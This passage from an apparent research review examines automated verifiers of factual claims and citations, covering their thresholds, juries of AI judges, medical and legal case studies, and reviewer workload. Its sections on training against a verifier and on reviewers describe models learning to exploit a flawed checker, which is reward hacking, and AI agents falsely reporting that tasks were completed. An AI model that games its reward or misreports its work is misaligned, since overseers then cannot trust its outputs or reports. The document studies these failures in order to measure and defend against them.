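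Some models return only a verdict, so developers have no score to set a threshold on. They can still make these models stricter or more lenient by rewording the prompt, but the effect is hard to control. When Kim and colleagues tried four wordings on four models, each model's false alarm rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

A developer who doesn't know the base rate or the costs can instead decide what share of false claims the verifier must catch. Goo and colleagues do this for citations with a conformal guard, a method that sets the threshold by rank. Their verifier's score is high when a passage seems to support a claim, so low scores are suspicious. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, the guard works as follows:

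1. Collect $n$ citations that people have judged unsupported.
2. Score them with the verifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1) \times 0.9 \rceil$, rounding up, as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

With 25 known unsupported citations, $k$ is 24. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as these 25, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions among theirs. In 24 of those positions, its score is no higher than the cut-off, so the guard has a 24/26, or 92%, chance of catching it. Goo and colleagues measured 92% in repeated trials of this size. When they used the 90th percentile of the 25 scores without adjusting for sample size, the catch rate was 85%. With about 200 citations, the two methods gave almost the same result.

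The proof doesn't depend on how good the verifier is or how its scores are distributed, but the 90% guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. With 25 citations, about 27% of calibration sets would produce a cut-off that catches less than 90% in the long run. With fewer than nine citations, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag everything.

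The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A verifier that assigned scores at random would also catch 90% of unsupported citations, by flagging about 90% of all citations. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a filter for unwanted email that sets its threshold on legitimate messages instead. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

Both methods can fail when the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Goo and colleagues calibrated their guard on easy errors, in which a claim was paired with a passage from the right paper that didn't support it. The resulting cut-off of 0.42 caught 90% of such errors but only 37% of the 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact, where the passage contradicts the claim. The verifier's ordinary verdicts, which carry no guarantee, caught 54% of those pairs.

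Raising the cut-off to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate but also brought the 46% flag rate mentioned earlier. With the original cut-off, the verifier flagged only 2.5% to 6% of the citations in machine-written answers. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact pairs as close to the hardest errors a guard would have to detect, so the catch rate in real use probably lies between 37% and 90%.

Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on at least 200 flagged citations from the system being checked. This can't correct a cut-off that is too low. Every flagged citation scored at or below the old cut-off, so a new one based on them can't be higher. The calibration set also has to include unsupported citations that the guard missed, which means labeling a random sample. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them requires labeling about 4,000 citations.

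Other tests confirm that the guarantees don't always hold when the new data differs from the calibration data. *ConformalGuard* set a classifier's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on one email collection, but the rate on another collection was 2.1%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a similar method for filtering an open model's claims was unreliable when the calibration claims came from GPT-4.

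### Majority votes and minority vetoes

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several verifiers. In the study of feedback on student programs, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if a few judges mark it invalid. A four-vote veto caught 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

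Missing votes also affect the veto less. A rule that requires eight "valid" votes counts a missing vote as a vote against the item, whereas a veto ignores it. Before Jain and colleagues repaired the badly formatted verdicts, the majority vote's estimates of the share of valid feedback from a model were off by up to 14.8 percentage points. The repair reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. It hardly affected the veto, whose largest error after the repair was 2.8 points.

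They chose four because it worked best on their human-labeled items, so the veto might do slightly worse on new ones. The veto also caught far fewer invalid items than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single judge, which caught 53.5% of them but rejected more valid ones. By the cost rule, Gemini alone would be the better choice if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

Requiring fewer votes to reject an item would increase recall, but even if one vote were enough, the judges would catch less than three quarters of the invalid items, because none of the 14 caught the rest.

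The judges' errors were far from independent. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid items and rejected 4% of the valid ones, only about 2% of the invalid items would have gotten past all 14 judges. The four-vote veto would have caught about 48% of the invalid items and rejected only 0.2% of the valid ones, compared with the 4.5% it actually rejected.

### Why larger juries add little

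A common way to measure this loss is to ask how many independent judges would give as much information as the real jury. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

However many judges join, this can't exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.39, the limit is about 2.6 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used judges that pick the better of two answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did too, but some of their juries were one model asked several times. For those juries, the table gives the formula's result for five votes.

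| Jury | Source | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| One MiniMax model, five times | Yang and colleagues | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| One Qwen3 model, five times | Yang and colleagues | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |

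Kohli's task is the closest to checking a claim against a passage. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model was more accurate than the majority vote, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using a statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

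Asking the same model again helps even less. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is weak evidence that the votes are correlated, because independent votes would make a judge that is right less than half the time *less* accurate. Their predictions of jury accuracy are stronger evidence. These were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed the votes were independent, and by less than one when they accounted for the correlation.

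Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, because accurate judges all appear wrong when the label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of about 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.46.

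Leading models shared fewer errors with weaker models than with each other. Adding five small open models to a jury of six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed jury was right less often than the three leading models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more often on the other (71.3% against 68.0%). More independent votes don't guarantee a better verdict, because the added voters may be less accurate.

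Hossain and colleagues also designed voting rules that give less weight to judges who share errors. But when they used a small labeled sample from each of eight factuality datasets to choose the best rule, they ended up with the plain majority vote every time.

### Sending unclear cases to a second check

A system can send some claims to a stronger check, such as a person or a slow search, instead of accepting or rejecting them immediately. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that if the quick verifier's score is well calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds. It accepts answers that are probably right, rejects those that are probably wrong, and sends the rest to the stronger check.

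Suppose a stronger check carries a penalty of 1, accepting a wrong answer 10 and rejecting a right one 4. For an answer with probability $p$ of being wrong, the expected penalty is $10p$ for accepting and $4(1-p)$ for rejecting. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to accept when $p$ is below 10%, reject when it is above 75% and run the stronger check in between. Kiyani and colleagues apply their penalties to the two error *rates*, so the base rate also affects where the thresholds fall.

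A verifier that gave every answer the same score, equal to the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The quick check saves work only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1 and those scores are well calibrated. Kim and colleagues' results show that models differ widely in this respect. Setting aside the tenth of the references on which Claude Opus 4.7 was least confident reduced its false alarm rate from 15% to 10%, while the same step left DeepSeek-V3.2's rate at 70%.

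Kiyani and colleagues also built a method that adjusts both thresholds as results from the stronger check come in. It sends a few random clear cases to the stronger check too, because otherwise wrong answers with high scores would go undetected. On small sudoku puzzles, using the stronger check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The method solved 43.1% with 2.9, while the quick verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on hard math problems, where the scores were less decisive. The guarantees assume that the stronger check is always right, which is reasonable for sudoku but less so for a person checking facts.

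Kim and colleagues tested a two-stage reference checker. Their program, bibtex-updater, first looks up each reference in several databases and compares the details. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references in the main set and passed the other 237 to a language model that could make further lookups. When the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and references that neither stage could settle were counted as bad, the system caught 99.0% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. On a second set, it caught the same share of bad references but flagged 5.8% of the real ones. If 2% of references were bad, about a quarter to a third of its flags would be right.

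Kim and colleagues call these results an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark and some of its checks mirror the benchmark's error types. The language model may also have contributed little. Claude accepted only two of the 237 references it received, and GPT-5.1 accepted 11, of which about ten were bad. The published counts imply that flagging all 237 without using a model would have given at least 99% recall and a false alarm rate of about 4%.

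In this benchmark, a reference that the program can't settle is almost always bad, because most of the real references come from well-indexed conferences. Ordinary reference lists also include books, reports and theses that the databases may lack. For those lists, the second stage would need to recognize real references that the program couldn't settle, an ability the benchmark hardly tests.

### Letting a model search freely

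Giving a language model the same kind of tools without a fixed first stage worked much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the bad references when it could call bibtex-updater at any point, but it also flagged 43% of the real ones, more than three times as many as without the tool. GPT-5.1 flagged 47% of the real references with bibtex-updater, almost the same as with direct access to databases.

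Kim and colleagues blame the habit of flagging a reference after one failed lookup. To measure its effect, they searched the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv for every reference, then applied three simple rules to the same results without using a language model.

| Rule | Bad references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 42% | 20% |
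| Flag if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The first rule, which mimics that habit, effectively lets a single vote reject a reference. The last rule avoids most false alarms, but it catches only references whose titles don't exist and misses those that give a real title with the wrong authors or venue. By also checking for these mismatches, bibtex-updater on its own catches 82% of bad references with a false alarm rate of 5%.

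Failed searches can also cause false alarms. One database blocked access during the tests, and a verifier that treats a blocked search as "no record found" would flag real papers.

Free access to tools doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater checked 341 references that ChatGPT had written on 42 topics. It caught 97.5% of the bad references and flagged only 4.5% of the real ones. These rates exclude 22 references on which it gave no verdict. The real references were journal articles that the databases covered well, so the model seldom had to interpret a partial match.

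### Training a verifier to reject claims

Training can improve the verifier itself. Zheng and colleagues began with small open models that accepted nearly every claim, and trained them on 1,447 examples of Claude Opus 4.8 checking a long answer. Claude was given the correct label for each claim but had to reach it through general knowledge or a real search, without mentioning the labels. In each example, it listed the claims, grouped related ones, searched where it was unsure, summarized the evidence and gave its verdicts. The researchers discarded examples with wrong verdicts, formatting errors or signs that Claude had used the labels.

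This training cut Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate from 89% to 42% on the machine-labeled set and from 90% to 36% on the human-labeled one. At the 32% base rate estimated earlier for the machine-labeled set, the model's scores imply that it also rejected more supported claims, with its false alarm rate rising from about 4% to 13%. Balanced accuracy still rose from about 54% to 73%, so the model got better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

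The gains varied between models. On the human-labeled set, a trained Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 59% of the unsupported claims. The training labels came from the older VERISCORE pipeline, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes.

The trained Qwen3-8B's stated confidence would be a poor guide to which claims need a second check, because its verdicts were right more often on claims it marked as low confidence (80%) than on those it marked as medium (67%). It was right on 85% of the claims it marked as high confidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, for which the model writes searches too broad to settle a detail such as a date.

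In an optional second stage, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on verdicts it still got wrong despite finding enough evidence. They copied the model's whole output, corrected only the wrong verdicts, and trained the model to prefer the corrected copy. Both copies contained the same claims, searches and evidence, so the training couldn't reward a different writing style or a longer search. They also compared the copies using only the words "supported" and "unsupported".

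Of the 794 pairs, 405 changed "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 did the reverse. Because the pairs go in both directions, no fixed answer satisfies all of them, and the model has to use the evidence. If every pair were of the first kind, a model could satisfy them all by calling every claim unsupported, which would eliminate false acceptances but make the verifier useless.

This second stage had a much smaller effect than the first. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted on the machine-labeled set from 38.5% to 34.2% and raised macro-F1 from 71.8% to 72.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model became better at rejecting unsupported claims instead of just rejecting more claims. The evidence for that is weak, because the same scores imply that false alarms rose by about two points, so balanced accuracy improved by only about one point.

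## Verifiers as safety filters

When a verifier flags a claim, a system can block the claim, send it to a person for review, warn the reader, or lower the reward of the model that wrote it. A verifier that is good enough for one of these uses may do harm in another.

### Four jobs for the same verdicts

When 5% of 10,000 claims are false, the example verifier flags 350 of the 500 false claims and accepts the other 150. It also flags 950 true claims.

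If the system automatically deletes or rewrites everything the verifier flags, false alarms cause most of the new harm. The 150 missed false claims would have reached readers even without the filter, but the 950 true claims are deleted or rewritten only because the verifier flagged them. Blocking whole responses makes this worse, because a single false alarm can block an entirely correct answer.

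When a person reviews the flags, a false alarm only takes up the time needed to dismiss it. At five minutes per claim, checking the 1,300 flags would take about 108 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 claims. The false claims the verifier misses do the harm, because the reviewer never sees them. Lin and colleagues take this approach to peer reviews, using recall to judge detection and the false alarm rate to judge how much people have to read.

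Showing warnings to readers can mislead them about both flagged and unflagged claims. In the example, 73% of the warnings would cast doubt on true statements, and readers might assume that someone had checked the 150 false claims that had no warning.

In training, false acceptances are the main danger, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Automatic correction of cardiology answers

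*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a system that corrects its own answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages, and flagged any claim that a passage contradicted. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims, in up to three rounds. The test used four retrieval methods with three runs each, for a total of 1,920 answers.

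The researchers examined all 606 flags from the first round, and a physician confirmed the real errors.

| The flagged claim | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the retrieval method. The best method searched only the relevant section of the guideline, which was known in advance.

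The 284 correct flags covered 59 distinct errors. The best retrieval method caught 47 of them (80%) across its three runs combined, but a single run caught only 41% on average. The 59 include only errors that at least one version of the system flagged, so neither percentage accounts for errors that every version missed.

Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times to catch more errors. However, each run apparently began with a new answer, so an error caught in only one run may not have been in the other two answers. The results therefore don't show how much it would help to check the same answer three times.

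A blind check gives a better estimate of recall. The physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. After adjusting for the sampling method, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 missed errors among 14,274 accepted claims. The verifier caught 284, so its recall on false claims was about 39%, with an interval from 23% to 75%. The verifier flagged only about 2% of true claims, but half of its flags were wrong because only about 5% of all claims were false.

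False alarms can do harm when they lead to rewriting. Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 errors, but it also made 15 correct claims false after the verifier had wrongly flagged them. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only claims that the verifier still flagged at the end. If the rewriting didn't change the errors that the verifier had accepted, there was almost one such error for every four final answers.

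### A test against clinicians' labels

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, measured recall more directly. They used MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked false passages. GPT-5.4 compared each claim with ten passages from the medical literature and labeled it supported, refuted, ambiguous or lacking evidence. They counted a sentence as flagged if GPT-5.4 flagged any claim in it.

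The study counts a sentence with an error as a positive, so its recall is the share of false claims caught. The table shows the results for all 10,174 sentences, 224 of which the clinicians marked as wrong, and for 225 sentences that five clinicians rechecked. The false alarm rates and the precision on the full set follow from the published scores.

| Sentences and verdicts counted as flags | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
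|---|---|---|---|
| All, "refuted" only | 17% | 6.5% | 6% |
| All, everything except "supported" | 45% | 32% | 3% |
| Rechecked, "refuted" only | 26% | 12% | 56% |
| Rechecked, everything except "supported" | 56% | 39% | 47% |

The rechecked set consists of the sentences that the original clinicians marked as wrong, and the second group agreed about only 86 of them. Some of the others left something out but said nothing false. Recall on the full set is therefore probably too low, since the verifier is penalized for accepting sentences that may be correct. The 26% is more reliable, although the second group saw the verdicts and reasoning of six verifiers, which may have influenced their labels. The second group also didn't look for errors that the first group missed, so some of the false alarms on the full set may be real errors.

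GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the refuted claims in SciFact using the same collection of medical literature, which contains about 90% of the papers needed to check the claims in that dataset. A developer who relied on that benchmark would greatly overestimate how many errors the verifier catches in ordinary medical answers.

Searching the web instead of the medical literature lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. One answer contained the false claim that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". Orthostatic hypotension is a drop in blood pressure that can cause dizziness. The verifier flagged the claim when it had medical texts but accepted it when it had web pages, including one from a university hospital that used the two terms interchangeably.

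### Re-reading every flag

A second model can remove some of a verifier's false alarms. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant that answers clinical questions for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and runs offline on an Android device. To choose a generator for it, Ren gave several models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and looked for answers that went beyond those passages. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, had a precision of only 0.36 to 0.57 because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals, so Ren had GPT-5 re-read every flagged answer.

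For the configuration Ren chose, GPT-5 confirmed 99 flags, or 3.3% of the answers. Based on the published counts, Lynx's precision for this configuration is about 75%, well above the stated range, perhaps because the range comes from a different sample.

The second model can also be wrong. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flags in the cardiology study, it agreed with 234 of the 284 correct flags, but also with 113 of the 235 flags where the verifier had misjudged a correct claim. Keeping only the flags it agreed with would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but discarded 50 correct flags.

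Re-reading flagged answers also can't recover errors that the detector missed. Ren had GPT-5 check 50 accepted answers for each configuration. Extrapolating from these checks raised the estimated share of unfaithful answers for the chosen configuration from 3.3% to 23%. Ren considers the higher figure unreliable because GPT-5 penalized long answers for sound details that the passages didn't mention. But without a trustworthy check of accepted answers, Ren's statement that Lynx catches almost everything has little support.

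All of this testing was offline. A planned field test did not take place, so Ren has no data on how the assistant performs in clinics.

### Legal citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and built a benchmark for detecting them. Most of its texts are excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with planted errors. The test portion has 390 texts and, judging by the published recall figures, 314 errors. The models had to find the cited opinions themselves, unlike in Verma's test. As agents, they could search the web and a free database of court opinions in up to 30 steps.

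| Model | Recall without tools | Recall as agent | Precision as agent | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 84% | 41% | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 67% | 17% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 65% | 29% | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 55% | 21% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 41% | 12% | 7.5 |

Searching helped every model catch more errors, but longer searches didn't always help more. GPT-OSS-120B took the most steps and repeated a citation lookup in 57% of the texts. GPT-5 spent more of its steps searching inside the opinions it had found, which is necessary to verify a quotation or a legal argument. GPT-5 might have caught more errors with a higher step limit, because more than a third of its misses happened when it ran out of steps.

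Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a commercial agent program. The next table gives recall for each type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| The text misstates what the court decided | 83% | 60% | 66% |
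| The page number is wrong | 53% | 19% | 4% |

Page numbers are hard to check partly because free databases often lack them. Misstated decisions are more worrying, both because they can mislead a court and because even GPT-5 missed about one in six.

GPT-5 caught 265 errors and raised about 385 false alarms. Claude Code caught about 197 errors and raised about 62 false alarms, for a precision of 76%. A law clerk with time to check every flag might prefer GPT-5. Claude Code would be the better choice for automatic blocking, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong, even though errors were more common in this test than they would be in most filings.

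Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. It lacked 132 of the genuine citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%.

### Training a model against a verifier

A model in training adapts to the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the model earns 1 point when the verifier accepts an answer and 0 when it flags one. With recall $R$ and false alarm rate $A$, the average reward is $1-A$ for a correct answer and $1-R$ for a wrong one. The difference is

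$$(1-A)-(1-R) = R-A$$

which is Youden's J, or 0.6 for the example verifier. If the errors are random, the model still gets more reward for correct answers on average, so it mostly just learns more slowly.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, most of them about math or code. In one study, by Lv and colleagues, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions only lowered a Qwen model's final math test score from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, and random errors can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited.

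Verifier errors are far more dangerous when the model being trained can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. Few answers contain the word before training, so a flaw like this may barely affect the error rate a developer measures then, but training makes such answers common. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, answers that exploited it did not become common.

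False alarms can also change a model's behavior. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to factual claims. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few dealt with open-ended text. Still, a verifier that accepted vague claims would reward vagueness, and one that flagged true claims about obscure subjects would train the model to avoid those subjects.

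### Reviewers and their workload

People learn about a live system's precision as they review its flags, but to measure recall they must also check what it accepted. *ADR* (2026) reports precision figures for a security monitor that watches AI agents at a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real threats and 17% to be real but harmless events, such as the company's own security tests. The other 49% were false alarms. The monitor doesn't check factual claims, but it shows how much of a review team's time false alarms can take.

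This workload can be hard to see in benchmark results. *HalluGuard* (2025) presents a small model for checking whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's documents. On RAGTruth, the model caught 78% of the unsupported claims and accepted 91% of the supported ones. The counts imply 984 correct flags and about 1,400 false alarms, so only 41% of the flags were correct.

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flags, the verifier has to rank the most suspicious cases first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on AI agents that said they had completed a task when they hadn't. With enough reviewers to check 10% of the cases, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were right. The best language-model judge found 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection.

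Human reviewers also miss errors. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), 58 of 60 machine-written outputs contained fabrications before human review and 45 did afterward. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler errors, such as plausible new claims and dropped qualifiers. Adding a human reviewer may therefore do little to catch the errors that are also hardest for verifiers to detect.

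### How readers respond

Readers may trust a verdict even when it is wrong. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), people judged political headlines with the help of verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the model correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines. But it labeled 20% of the true headlines false and gave an unsure verdict on 65%, so it correctly labeled only 15% of them true.

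According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), these verdicts did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. The paper's own experiment, which used recent headlines and a live chatbot with web access, had better results. In both experiments, wrong verdicts significantly changed what people believed.

Showing readers how uncertain a model is doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot errors. Marking it for each relationship between facts made people click fewer links and search the web less. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which uncertainty information did reduce overreliance, so the format and the task probably matter. The paper also notes that few people inspect the sources behind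 an answer, which makes links to evidence a weak safeguard.

### When a filter is worth using

The best argument for these filters is that they can point reviewers to likely errors at low cost, even when many of their flags are wrong. In the cardiology study, a flagged claim was about 15 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one, and writing, checking and correcting an answer cost less than two cents. A reviewer who read only the 606 flagged claims, out of almost 15,000, would have found more than a third of the errors. In the legal study, the agents also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs.

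A second verifier can help reviewers find errors that the first one accepted. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims in the cardiology study. The physician found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims that GPT-5.4 had not disputed.

The main argument against filters is that they may make people less careful about the errors that remain. Suppose a filter removes 39% of errors, and readers without a filter would notice half of them. If readers who trust the filter notice fewer than about 18% of the remaining errors, more errors will go unnoticed than with no filter.

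This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to notice as the ones the filter removed, but they are probably harder to notice. All five errors the physician found among the accepted cardiology claims were close to the truth. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another presented a moderately strong recommendation as one of the strongest. A filter that removes invented cases and absurd claims can leave a text that looks more reliable than it is.

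The evidence therefore supports using verifiers to decide what people should check first, but not treating a verifier's acceptance as proof that a medical or legal answer is safe to act on.

### What developers should report

Before relying on a verifier, a developer should report:

- what the system does with flagged and undecided claims, and whether a flag means "false" or only "unsupported";
- recall for each important type of error, measured on errors that the system makes in ordinary use, with the number of examples;
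- the false alarm rate for claims and the share of flawless responses that the verifier flags;
- the expected base rate, the precision at that rate, and the number of flags that reviewers would have to handle;
- the error rate among accepted claims, based on a random sample that experts check without seeing the verdicts;
- how often corrections fix errors or create new ones, and how often reviewers and readers make the right decision after seeing a verdict;
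- the model version, prompt, source of evidence and test date.

The sample of accepted claims has to be fairly large. If experts check 300 and find no errors, the real error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

For a verifier used in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend trying to trick the verifier and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while that score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the verifier's mistakes.
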